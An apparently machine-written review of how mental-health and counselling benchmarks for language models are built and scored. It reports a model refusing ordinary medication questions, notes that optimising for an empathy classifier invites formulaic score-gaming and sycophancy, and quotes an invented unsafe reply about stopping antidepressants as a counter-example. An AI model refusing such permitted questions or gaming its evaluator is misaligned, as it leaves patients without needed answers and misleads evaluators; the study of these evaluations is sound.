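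NBCC keeps its exam questions confidential, so benchmark developers collect practice questions from the web and apply the real exam's pass mark, which experts set for different questions. If the practice questions are easier than the real ones, a model could reach the pass mark on the benchmark but fail the real exam.

The questions also have to cover the subject. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptPsy*, a benchmark for Chinese psychology, measured this as

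$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{required concepts that the questions test}}{\text{all required concepts}}$$

The 232 psychology questions in CMMLU, a general test of knowledge in Chinese, cover only 59% of the 84 chapters in the syllabus. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy ranged from 0% in some chapters to 100% in others. Some of that spread is chance, since there were only about five questions per covered chapter, but it shows how much a score can depend on which topics the developers include.

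ConceptPsy draws on a list of 1,383 concepts in twelve subjects. GPT-4 wrote four questions on each concept, and 4,573 of the roughly 5,500 questions remained after three psychologists reviewed them. This covers the syllabus much better, but the syllabus is mostly academic psychology. Only 156 questions are about clinical and counselling psychology, while 311 are about statistics.

The wrong options, known as distractors, largely determine how hard a question is. In an example from *PsychCounsel-Bench* (Zeng, 2025), Juanita is sociable, relaxed and energetic, and the test-taker must classify her on Eysenck's dimensions of personality. The answer is "extroverted and stable". A reader who has never heard of Eysenck could match "sociable" with "extroverted" and "relaxed" with "stable", and probably no one would choose a distractor like "intrinsically motivated". Good distractors are mistakes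 that partly trained people make, which is one reason to try questions out on candidates first.

Whole questions written by a language model may be too easy for other models, like the wrong options that GPT-4 wrote for PsyEval's crisis test. In *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian mental-health ethics, Llama3-8B got 56% of the AI-written questions right but only 29% of the real exam questions. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 21 real questions, of which it answered six correctly. With so few, its true accuracy on real questions could be anywhere from about 14% to 50%, which is still below its score on the AI-written ones. EmoLlama-13B, which is fine-tuned for mental health, did best on the real questions, but 21 are too few to rank models reliably.

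### Data leakage

Practice questions are on the public web, often with answers and explanations, so they can end up in a language model's training data. A model trained on a question may answer it from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?*, Nguyen, Taher and colleagues (2024) checked their benchmark, CounselingBench, for leakage. They gave a language model the first half of each question and compared its continuation with the real second half. No continuation passed their similarity threshold of 0.9, though seven passed 0.8. They concluded that memorisation could not explain the scores.

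That conclusion is too strong, because the check can detect a model that recites a question, but a model may recognise the right option without being able to recite anything. A better check would compare scores on the public questions with scores on new ones of the same difficulty. Rewording the public questions is an easier substitute. When the ConceptPsy team had another model paraphrase their questions, the score of the Chinese model Yi-34B-Chat fell from 85% to 82%. They suggest that the score may have fallen because the paraphrases, which nobody had reviewed, were worse questions.

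### What the exam benchmarks found

| | PsychCounsel-Bench | CounselingBench | ConceptPsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on | National Counselor Examination | National Clinical Mental Health Counseling Examination | Chinese postgraduate entrance exam |
| Questions | 2,252 | 1,612, on 138 cases | 4,573 |
| Pass mark used | About 70% | 63% | None |
| OpenAI's best model in the test | GPT-4o, 94.36% | GPT-4o, 78% | GPT-4, 84% |
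| Human score | None | None (90% assumed for experts) | 82%, from one counsellor |

PsychCounsel-Bench was too easy for strong models when it came out. Even GPT-3.5-turbo scored 82.5%, well above the pass mark. Four models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, got the same score of 26.20%. Zeng attributes this to their small size and lack of specialised training.

A fault in the set-up is much more likely. If a model picks the same option every time and that option is right for 26.20% of the questions, its weighted precision (another measure in the results) is 0.262² = 6.86%. All four models have exactly that value. Gemma-7B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B but scored 70.68%. The identical scores are therefore not evidence that small models lack psychological knowledge.

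CounselingBench is harder and closer to clinical work, because each question comes with a case study. GPT-4o's scores in September 2024 varied by competency:

| Competency | Questions | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Intake, assessment and diagnosis | 460 | 80.8% |
| Counselling skills and interventions | 599 | 77.4% |
| Treatment planning | 253 | 75.0% |
| Professional practice and ethics | 274 | 74.9% |
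| Core counselling attributes | 23 | 60.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models struggle with core counselling attributes, such as awareness of how one's own beliefs affect a client. But this category has only 23 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Llama3-70B beat GPT-4o in it, apparently by one question. The categories are also uncertain, because two psychiatrists sorted the questions independently and agreed on only 845 of the 1,612. A counsellor decided the rest.

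The team also compared 13 medically fine-tuned models with their base models. The base model did better in ten pairs, and across all pairs the base models scored an average of 4.2 points higher. MentaLLaMA-13B, for example, scored 45.2%, compared with 52.6% for the chat version of LLaMA2-13B.

Three experts then reviewed 100 wrong answers from each of two models, Llama3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model built on it. They attributed 46 of Llama3's errors to missing knowledge and 21 to misreading the case. For OpenBioLLM, the counts were 29 and 36. Medical fine-tuning may therefore have added facts but made the model worse at reading cases. The published p-value (below 0.001) overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if Llama3's counts were exact. A standard test comparing two samples gives a p-value of about 0.02.

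All these scores are now out of date. Newer models do far better than GPT-4 did on psychiatric licensing questions, so they would probably score well above GPT-4o's 78% on CounselingBench.

### Diagnosis when someone else conducts the interview

To make a diagnosis, a psychiatrist first has to establish which symptoms are present. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues compared models with clinicians on this step in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (npj Digital Medicine, July 2026). Psychiatrists interviewed an actor who improvised a patient with depression, then one with mania and one with schizophrenia. The recordings were new, so they could not have been in any model's training data.

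Three senior psychiatrists agreed on a reference rating for each of 100 symptoms: absent, present or not assessable. Ten models read the transcripts, while 108 clinicians at three German hospitals watched one or more of the videos. The best result came from GPT-5.1, using the majority answer from three runs:

| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Average clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81% | 79% |
| Mania | 76% | 68% |
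| Schizophrenia | 60% | 58% |
| Overall | 72% | 68% |

None of the differences on individual interviews was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the clinicians were still in training, and their scores ranged from 36% to 89%. The researchers also chose the best of ten models on the same three interviews they used for the comparison, which they acknowledge inflates that model's score.

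Another asymmetry is that GPT-5.1 had the benefit of a majority vote, while the clinicians' average is for people working alone. If we instead take the clinicians' most common answer for each symptom, they made 69 errors in 300 ratings (77% correct) and GPT-5.1 made 84 (72% correct).

The two groups made different mistakes. In 44 of their 69 errors, the clinicians rated a symptom as present or absent when the experts thought the interview didn't provide enough information. GPT-5.1 more often erred in the other direction, calling symptoms "not assessable" when the experts had ruled them out. It did this partly because it couldn't see the patient. Nine of the symptoms, including motor restlessness and blunted affect (reduced emotional expression), depend on observation, and GPT-5.1 got all nine wrong in the schizophrenia interview.

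Because the errors differed, Lenz and colleagues simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians. In the depression interview, the model was right on 69% of the disputed ratings, compared with 63% for board-certified clinicians and 42% for a random choice between the two original answers. In the schizophrenia interview, the board-certified clinicians did better than the model (59% compared with 52%), but there were only three of them.

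### Diagnosis when the model conducts the interview

GPT-5.1 worked from interviews that trained psychiatrists had conducted. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead had models interview virtual patients built from 1,193 anonymised hospital records covering 76 disorders. Twelve models, eight experts and fourteen medical trainees had to question these patients, order examinations, write a clinical note, make a diagnosis and plan treatment.

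The results below are percentages, except for empathy. The two models shown had the highest averages.

| | Experts | Trainees | GPT-5.5 | Baichuan-M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts obtained in the interview | 82.4 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 51.3 |
| Examinations ordered | 91.9 | 71.1 | 23.0 | 24.8 |
| Facts in the clinical note | 88.7 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 50.5 |
| Category of disorder | 90.6 | 81.4 | 70.2 | 80.6 |
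| Ranking of specific disorders | 83.2 | 72.6 | 49.9 | 43.2 |
| Average of the five | 87.4 | 77.2 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Expressed empathy (1–5) | 1.22 | 1.63 | 1.50 | 1.29 |

Baichuan-M2, the strongest medical model, trailed the experts by 37.28 points. Yang and colleagues report this as the gap for the strongest model, but GPT-5.5 trailed by slightly less (35.8).

Part of the gap may come from how the test scored examinations. It compared each list with the examinations in the patient's hospital record, so a model could lose marks for a reasonable choice that the hospital didn't make. Without this measure, GPT-5.5 would still trail the experts by about 28 points.

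The models were especially weak at assessing mental status, which includes mood, thinking, perception and insight. GPT-5.5 obtained 85% of the information about the patient's main complaint but only 56% of that about mental status. Patients usually volunteer their main complaint, but a clinician often has to ask about hallucinations or notice disordered thinking.

A judge model, using only the text, scored most of the models higher than the experts on empathy. The highest score was 2.16 out of 5, for MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that scored 3% on ranking specific disorders. Judge models also rated QwQ-32B above the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54), although it scored 26% on ranking disorders and the experts scored 83%. The judge models may have rewarded models for writing out more of their reasoning, whether or not it led to the right diagnosis.

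### From a passed exam to competent counselling

Zeng treats passing the counselling exam as the first step in deciding whether a model can act as a counsellor, since people have to pass it too. The full argument would go like this:

1. The model scores above the pass mark on practice questions.
2. A model that does so would also pass the real exam.
3. Passing the real exam shows that the model has the knowledge an entry-level counsellor needs.
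4. A model with that knowledge can counsel competently.

The first premise is true of many models. The second is plausible for the best ones, since a score of 94% would still be high after allowing for easier questions and some leakage, but it is much less certain for a model that scores 72%. The third is reasonable for written knowledge, because NBCC designs the exam around what counsellors do.

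The fourth premise is false, and Zeng accepts that passing the exam is not sufficient. For people, the exam is one of several requirements. NBCC expects candidates to have completed, or nearly completed, a graduate counselling degree that includes a course in helping relationships, and passing doesn't guarantee certification. The exam was not meant to test someone who had read all the textbooks but never spoken to a client, which is roughly a language model's position.

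One problem is that exam questions supply facts that a counsellor would have to learn from the client, who may be hard to interview. An example in CounselingBench describes an angry 26-year-old man with schizophrenia who believes that someone is poisoning his food. The model receives his diagnosis, a description of his hallucinations and the information that he denies suicidal thoughts, then has to say which symptom a particular scale measures.

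The two diagnostic studies suggest that this difference matters. GPT-5.1 matched the average clinician when psychiatrists had already asked the questions, but the newer GPT-5.5 did far worse than even trainees when it had to ask them itself. The studies used different patients, tasks and clinicians, so their results aren't directly comparable. Researchers could measure how much of GPT-5.5's deficit comes from poor questioning by giving it the transcripts of the experts' interviews in MentalHospital and asking it for a diagnosis.

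Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can write a good response. In a sample NCE question about how a counsellor would build a therapeutic alliance, one of the four options is "Give an empathetic response." A model can choose that option without being able to write such a response. NBCC lists using silence and repairing a rupture with a client among the relevant skills for the clinical exam, but the exam tests them only through multiple-choice questions.

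One exchange in MentalHospital shows how hard it can be to combine fact-finding with empathy. A patient mentioned anxiety and strange sounds. GPT-5.5 immediately asked whether the sounds were like whispering in the ear or came from outside. Over the interview it obtained 90% of the relevant facts, but the judge model gave it 1 out of 5 for empathy. Qwen3-14B said that this sounded frightening, reassured the patient and asked to hear more. It scored 4 for empathy but obtained only 7.5% of the facts. A good clinician would reassure the patient and then ask about the sounds.

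The best argument for exam benchmarks is that clinical knowledge is necessary, though not sufficient, and easy to test. A chatbot that gives wrong information about stopping medication is dangerous even if its tone is warm. Running 1,612 questions after each round of training takes little effort, while the senior psychiatrists in the German study needed about three hours to agree on the ratings for a single interview. It makes sense to rule out models that score poorly before asking clinicians to evaluate the rest.

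How much clinical knowledge a model needs depends on its purpose. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on synthetic therapy conversations. These models did worse on CounselingBench than the original Llama3-8B, but therapists preferred their sessions to those of other mental-health models. Requiring a minimum exam score could have excluded them before therapists evaluated their sessions.

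A low score can also reflect the answer format. CAMEL, another counselling model based on Llama3-8B, scored 0.35 out of 1 on the same benchmark when it had to answer immediately and 0.61 when it could reason first. Before rejecting a model for lack of knowledge, developers should read some of its raw answers.

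## Choosing how to score a written reply

Reading every reply is practical for a few dozen, but a developer comparing several versions of a model may have thousands. Free text has no answer key, so someone has to decide what a good reply must contain and how to check for it. The options range from counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer, which takes almost no effort, to having clinicians write separate criteria for every conversation.

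An invented example makes the scoring methods easier to compare. A user writes, "My antidepressant makes me feel like a zombie. Can I just stop taking it?" The human-written reference answer is "Please don't stop taking your tablets without talking to your doctor first."

One model gives good advice about stopping an antidepressant: "Coming off them suddenly can make you ill. Could you ring your doctor before changing anything?" Another model replies, "You can stop taking your tablets without talking to your doctor first." This is dangerous because stopping abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms and a relapse.

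### Counting shared words

BLEU, one of the scores in PsyEval's counselling task, comes from machine translation. It measures how many of a reply's word sequences also occur in the reference answer:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right), \qquad B = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here p_n is the share of the reply's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, c is the length of the reply and r is the length of the reference. The factor B lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference. Without it, a reply of only a few words likely to appear in the reference could score very well.

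The dangerous reply has twelve words, the same as the reference, so B is 1. Its last ten words match the reference exactly. That gives 10 of 12 single words, 9 of 11 pairs, 8 of 10 triples and 7 of 9 four-word sequences:

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{10}{12}\times\frac{9}{11}\times\frac{8}{10}\times\frac{7}{9}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.81$$

The good reply shares only the words "your doctor" with the reference. Because the two have no three-word sequence in common, p_3 is zero, and so is BLEU. (Some programs replace the zero p_3 with a small number, but the score stays very low.) BLEU therefore gives an excellent score to the reply that could hurt someone and the lowest possible score to the safe one.

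The same problem arises in less extreme examples. A sentence can be translated in a limited number of ways, but two good counsellors may answer the same message with hardly any words in common. Giving BLEU several reference answers helps a little, but nobody could write down every good reply.

ROUGE, a family of scores related to BLEU, measures how much of the reference appears in the reply. In *Exploring the potential of lightweight large language models*, Maurya, Rajput and colleagues (2025) used ROUGE and BLEU to compare four small models they had fine-tuned on about 20,500 mental health questions and answers. BART-base, a model with 139 million parameters, had the highest score on every ROUGE and BLEU measure. Its ROUGE-1 score (for single words) was 0.47, and its BLEU score was 25.4 out of 100.

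They also reported perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text. For a reference answer of N tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_\phi(r_j \mid q,\, r_{<j})\right)$$

Perplexity is calculated from the same log-probabilities that fine-tuning maximises, so low perplexity means that the model has learned to predict answers like those in the collection. It can be calculated without anyone reading a reply, so it can't ensure consistent and coherent conversations, although Maurya and colleagues write that it does. They also had people assess the replies for empathy and context.

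BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity are biased towards the fine-tuned model when a developer uses them to test whether fine-tuning helped. Maurya and colleagues took their test answers from the same four collections as their training answers. A model trained on such a collection learns its typical length, phrasing and common advice, so its scores improve even if its counselling is no better. A base model that gave wiser advice in its own style would score worse.

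### Variety and similarity of meaning

Distinct-n needs no reference answer. It is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The reply "I hear you. I hear you. I hear you." contains nine words but only three different ones, so its distinct-1 is 3/9 = 0.33. Its distinct-2 is 3/8 = 0.38.

A low distinct-1 score is a useful sign that a model is stuck repeating itself, as the fine-tuned models in PsyEval often were, but it doesn't measure the quality of the advice. In the antidepressant case, the safe reply scores 15/16 and the dangerous one 11/12, which is nearly the same. Longer texts also tend to score lower because common words such as "you" and "the" recur, so a comparison is only fair between replies of similar length.

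BERTScore tries to get round the problem of different wording. It uses BERT, the small language model behind PsyEval's safety classifier, to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. Tokens with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. If x_i are the vectors of the reference and y_j those of the reply, all scaled to length 1, then

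$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j\, x_i^{\top} y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i\, x_i^{\top} y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each token in one text is matched with the most similar token in the other. Recall (R) is the average similarity over the tokens in the reference, precision (P) is the average over the tokens in the reply, and F combines the two.

"Ring" can now get some credit for resembling "talking to", so the safe reply would score much better than it did on BLEU. But the dangerous reply would probably still score higher. Ten of its twelve words exactly match words in the reference, and the other two are "you can" in place of "please don't". Words that reverse the meaning of medical advice are often very short, and an average over all the words gives them little weight.

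The best available test of these scores against doctors' ratings comes from general medicine. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, collected 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases and had seven models answer them. Three specialists rated each answer for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. Their ratings agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85.

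GPT-4's answers received the highest ratings, averaging 4.77, so the researchers used them as reference answers and scored the other 150 against them. They then measured how closely each automatic score ranked the answers in the same order as the specialists:

| Scoring method | Rank correlation with the specialists |
|---|---|
| METEOR (word overlap, allowing for related words) | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 |
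| BLEU | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 |
| Four open judge models, with the reference answer | 0.51–0.61 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with the reference answer | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 as judge, with the reference answer | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.24 to 0.41 is somewhat informative but too weak a basis for choosing between models. DeepSeek-R1-8B received the specialists' lowest average rating but ranked fairly high on several text scores. LLaMA3.2-3.2B tied with Mistral-7B on ROUGE-L at 0.22, although the specialists rated Mistral half a point higher.

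The gap between the text scores and GPT-4 may be somewhat exaggerated. GPT-4 was comparing other models' answers with its own, and it may be easier for a model to judge how far an answer departs from something it would have written. The specialists also rated only accuracy. Questions such as "What causes this disease?" have a fairly fixed set of correct facts, which should make a reference answer unusually helpful. Text scores would probably do worse on a message about loneliness, where the reference is one of many decent replies.

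### Training a classifier to recognise empathy

A developer can instead train a small classifier to recognise a particular quality. People first label a few thousand replies, and the classifier learns to reproduce their labels. It can then score a million replies with little compute and no reference answers, and it will give the same reply the same score every time.

EPITOME, the empathy scheme PsyEval adopted for its ratings, was designed for such a classifier. It divides empathy into three things a reply can do and rates each as absent, weak or strong. Suppose someone writes, "My dad hasn't rung since I told him I'm gay."

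- An emotional reaction expresses warmth or concern. "I'm so sorry, that's painful to read" is strong, while a vague "It'll be OK" is weak.
- An interpretation shows understanding of what the person feels. "I get it" is weak. "It sounds as though every quiet day feels like his answer" is strong, because it names something specific.
- An exploration asks about what the person has left out. "What happened?" is weak, and "Were the two of you close before this?" is strong.

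Scoring the parts of empathy separately is more informative than giving a single score. A model that always expresses sympathy but never asks questions could get the same overall score as one that asks good questions without warmth, though their developers would need to fix different problems.

All three describe expressed empathy, meaning what the words convey. They don't measure whether the reader feels understood or what the writer feels. Leaving out the writer's feelings matters less when the writer is a human volunteer, because we usually assume that someone who takes the time to write "I'm so sorry" feels at least some concern. We have no good reason to assume this about a language model. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), in which psychologists compared whole sessions by human peer counsellors and a language model, warns of "deceptive empathy" for this reason.

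Researchers don't yet know whether the difference matters to recovery. Arthur Bran Herbener, a psychologist at Aarhus University, told Dolan that they need to find out what warm language means to clients once they know a machine produced it. Researchers would have to ask the clients, because a classifier would give the same sentence the same score whether it came from a friend, a therapist or a chatbot.

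A reply can also express a lot of empathy and still make a serious mistake. The warm reply that missed the warning signs in the message about the dog would score high on all three parts of EPITOME. The reply expresses gladness (an emotional reaction), recognises that giving up the dog must have hurt (an interpretation) and asks what helped the person find peace (an exploration).

A chatbot can also learn to satisfy most of the scheme with one sympathetic phrase, one paraphrase and one closing question, whatever the person has said. If developers train a model to raise the classifier's score, they should expect more replies like this, and the score will stop distinguishing attentive replies from formulaic ones. It therefore helps to read a sample of the highest-scoring replies.

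### Borrowing scales from therapy research

Psychotherapy researchers have scored human therapists for decades, so their scales are an obvious place to look for a better method. On the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, also known as the Cognitive Therapy Scale, a trained observer scores eleven items from 0 to 6. The items cover general skills, such as understanding and collaboration, and techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), such as guided discovery, in which the therapist asks questions that help clients examine a belief for themselves. A total of 40 out of 66 is the usual threshold for competence.

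The scale assumes a whole session of CBT, in which the therapist sets an agenda with the client, paces the session, and reviews and assigns homework. A five-message chat has no homework to review and doesn't need an agenda. If a rater gives 0 for the agenda and homework items, the highest possible total falls from 66 to 54. The chatbot then needs 74% of the remaining points to reach the threshold of 40, while a therapist with a full session needs 61% of the total. Leaving the two items out would be fairer, but the threshold would no longer apply and somebody would have to establish a new one.

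Text also lacks many of the cues observers use when they score human therapists from audio or video, such as tone of voice and whether the therapist lets a silence run. A transcript contains only the words, and usually doesn't show how long the client took to type them.

The questions in the Working Alliance Inventory cover goals, tasks and the bond between client and therapist, and they presuppose that the two have worked together long enough to form an alliance. The inventory has versions for clients, therapists and observers. An observer who fills it in from a chat transcript has to guess how much the client trusts the chatbot. The client's own answers, if available, are much better evidence of that trust, but they don't show whether the chatbot deserved it.

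Two studies show how much the design matters when researchers apply the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale to chatbots. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes one, in which Sebastian Acevedo and colleagues at Emory University compared an experienced psychiatrist with ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model. Forty-three percent of the raters considered the psychiatrist "very skillful," compared with 16% for ChatGPT.

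In a study reported in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), 75 professionals and trainees rated only two therapy transcripts, one from a psychiatrist and one from ChatGPT-3.5. With so many raters, we can be fairly confident that the psychiatrist's transcript was better. We can't be confident about ChatGPT-3.5 in general, however many raters there are, because the study sampled only one of its sessions.

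In the other study, *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session each with a CBT chatbot. This is the study that Dolan reported in August 2026. The participants were university students with problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations. Each session took place in person and lasted 30 minutes, with an average of 49 messages exchanged. A second language model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move to the next phase of the session. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts.

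The chatbot reached 40 points in 30 of the 65 sessions (46%). Researchers who scored only one transcript could have concluded that the chatbot was competent or that it was not, depending on which session they picked.

To compare it with people, the team pooled earlier studies that had scored human therapists on the same scale. The humans averaged 40.3 points and the chatbot, after adjustment, 38.1. Herbener and colleagues also express the differences as Cohen's d, the gap measured in standard deviations:

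| Human studies used for comparison | Number | Chatbot compared with human therapists (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.30 |
| High quality | 6 | −0.08 |
| Medium quality | 5 | +0.52 |

The chatbot scored significantly below the human therapists overall, but it did not differ significantly from those in the high-quality studies and scored well above those in the medium-quality ones. The therapists in the other six studies, which were presumably of lower quality, must have scored very highly to make the overall difference negative. The chatbot's deficit therefore depends largely on the least trustworthy human studies. But six studies are too few to show that it equals human therapists.

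There are other reasons to treat the comparison with care. The graduate students knew they were rating an AI. The humans' scores came from other studies, with different raters and different clients. Dolan also reports a problem with the scale's fit, because raters had only text.

The scores on individual skills are probably more useful to a developer than the total. The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, and worse on identifying a client's key beliefs and guiding self-discovery. Those last two parts of CBT may require the therapist to disagree with the client. The scale was designed for human therapists and has no item for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm users too much. Herbener suggested to Dolan that assessing chatbots may require new methods that account for it.

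### Writing criteria for each conversation

A therapy scale asks the same eleven questions about every session. The alternative is to ask different questions about each conversation: what would a good clinician do here, and what would be a mistake? Clinicians write the answers down as criteria and give each one points, with negative points for mistakes. A judge model or a person then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. If w_i is the number of points for criterion i, and m_i is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

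$$s = \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i}{\sum_i \max(w_i,\,0)}$$

The numerator adds up all the points the reply earned, including deductions. The denominator is the total number of positive points available.

The criteria for the question about stopping an antidepressant might look like this. The third reply is new and longer. It expresses sympathy, asks which medicine the person takes, warns about withdrawal, recommends seeing the doctor, and then suggests halving the dose starting tonight.

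| Criterion | Points | Safe reply | Dangerous reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises contacting the doctor before stopping | +8 | met | – | met |
| Asks which medicine and what dose | +5 | – | – | met |
| Warns that stopping suddenly can cause illness | +4 | met | – | met |
| Acknowledges how unpleasant the side effects are | +3 | – | – | met |
| Says it is fine to stop without medical advice | −9 | – | met | – |
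| Suggests a specific change of dose | −6 | – | – | met |
| **Score** | | **12/20 = 0.60** | **−9/20 = −0.45** | **14/20 = 0.70** |

This ranks the safe reply above the dangerous one, which BLEU did not. The scores also come with reasons, so the developer can see that the safe reply should have asked about the medicine and shown some sympathy.

A weakness of this scoring is that the long reply beats the safe one even though it gives a stranger dosing advice without knowing what they take. Its other points outweigh the deduction. If the clinicians had set the deduction at 9 points, the long reply would have scored 0.55 and come second. The weights are a judgement about how much helpfulness can make up for a risk, not a medical fact, and they can decide which model wins.

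*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 809 measures of good and bad behaviour in simulated conversations, and the models' ranking changed with the weighting. The models differed by 15.9 percentage points in how often they did the desirable things and by 38.6 points in how often they avoided the undesirable ones. A single total would have hidden much of that difference. Benchmark developers could easily report earned points and deductions separately, and the deductions are especially relevant to readers who care about safety.

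### HealthBench and its mental-health questions

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known benchmark of this type. OpenAI worked on it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each one. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-4.1's decisions matched those of doctors about as well as doctors match one another, according to The Decoder.

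HealthBench conversations often have several exchanges, but the model under test writes only the next reply. The benchmark therefore can't test how a model would have steered the conversation up to that point, or how it would respond to the user's answer.

HealthBench's labels describe features such as emergency referrals but don't include the medical specialty, so it gives no separate score for psychiatry. Flathers and colleagues therefore made HealthBench-Psych. Claude Opus 4.8 first sorted the 5,000 HealthBench conversations by relevance to mental health. Three licensed clinicians then reviewed all those it had marked as relevant or borderline, mixed with 150 it had rejected. The clinicians wanted to keep nine of the 150 (6%). This was above the researchers' limit of 5%, so the researchers ran a second search, which found 14 more. The final set has 610 conversations.

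They tested 20 general-purpose models in a study published in August 2026. Three judge models scored the replies, and these are averages over the three:

| Model | Score (0–1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.627 | 0.606–0.647 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.624 | 0.605–0.643 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.620 | 0.598–0.641 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.612 | 0.589–0.634 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 | 0.589–0.629 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.591 | 0.569–0.613 |
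| GPT-4.1 | 0.512 | 0.486–0.537 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.446 | 0.419–0.471 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.176 | 0.149–0.201 |

The first five are the tied group mentioned earlier. A score of 0.62 means that a model earned 62% of the available points after deductions, not that 62% of its replies were safe.

Even the best models missed many of the points, and scores were much lower on the 119 hardest conversations, where Claude Opus 5 led with 0.415. GPT-3.5-turbo scored exactly 0 on them, presumably because its deductions exceeded its points and the method raises a negative average to zero.

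Newer models did not always score higher. Kimi K3 scored 0.568, clearly below Kimi K2.6, and Claude Fable 5 scored below Claude Opus 5. Flathers and colleagues conclude that the quality of mental-health conversations does not improve automatically as models get better at other things.

That may be right, but the scoring method could also explain the drop. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so a model that has learned to answer briefly could lose points without giving worse care. Flathers and colleagues released all the replies, so anyone can compare their lengths and check how much of the drop remains among replies of similar length.

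A good HealthBench-Psych score is also weak evidence about how a model handles a crisis, because only 19 of the 610 conversations are about suicide or self-harm. A model that scored 0 instead of full marks on all 19 would lose about 0.03 from its average. Mental health around pregnancy and birth is the largest topic, with 112 conversations, followed by anxiety with 84 and psychiatric medication with 69.

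Refusals also count as bad replies. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal to ten of the conversations, many of them questions about psychiatric medication, and scored about zero or less on each. Leaving out those ten raises its score from 0.620 to 0.631, which would put it first by a meaningless margin. It makes sense to count them, though, because an empty reply fails a patient who needs to know whether two drugs are safe together.

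None of the 20 models was fine-tuned for mental health. Developers of counselling models could test their own with fairly little effort, since the list of conversations and the scoring code are public. They would also learn whether their models can answer practical questions about medication and sleep, which counselling dialogues seldom cover.

### MentalHealthBench, and developers who score their own models

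OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, a mental-health benchmark, on 23 September 2026. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) says that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and scored replies by broad criteria fixed in advance. More than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped develop the new benchmark, which also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else.

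An automatically generated news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), gives the benchmark's size as 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria. The experts came from 22 countries, and the users in the conversations include teenagers, adults and carers. If these figures are right, there are just over four criteria per conversation, compared with nearly ten in HealthBench. Fewer criteria are quicker to check, and they may concentrate on what matters most. But each one then has a larger effect on the conversation's score, so a mistake by the judge distorts the score more. A reply is also more likely to contain a fault that no criterion covers.

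OpenAI made both HealthBench and MentalHealthBench, and it sells one of the models people will compare on them. Even without cheating, its staff may favour the sort of reply they have already been training their models to give when they decide which conversations to include and how to combine the experts' criteria. A developer can also choose when to publish, and is less likely to do so when its models score badly.

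HealthBench-Psych provides some reassurance about the older benchmark. Flathers and colleagues, who work at a Boston hospital and had no external funding for the study, used judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, all gave the highest score to Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. So any tilt in the criteria toward OpenAI's models was not strong enough to put them on top, at least for mental health.

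Published criteria can also end up in training data, just as exam questions can. A clinic choosing between chatbots could have its own staff write twenty or thirty conversations with scoring criteria and keep them private, so that no developer would have trained on them. With so few conversations, the clinic could detect only large differences between the chatbots.

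## Asking clinicians to rate replies, and whether they agree

Developers check most automatic scores against clinicians' ratings, and a clinic that writes its own scoring criteria depends on its staff applying them the same way. Two detailed studies have measured how much clinicians agree about language models' replies. Agreement looked high in one and was poor on every criterion in the other. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the studies and calculated agreement.

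### Running a rating study

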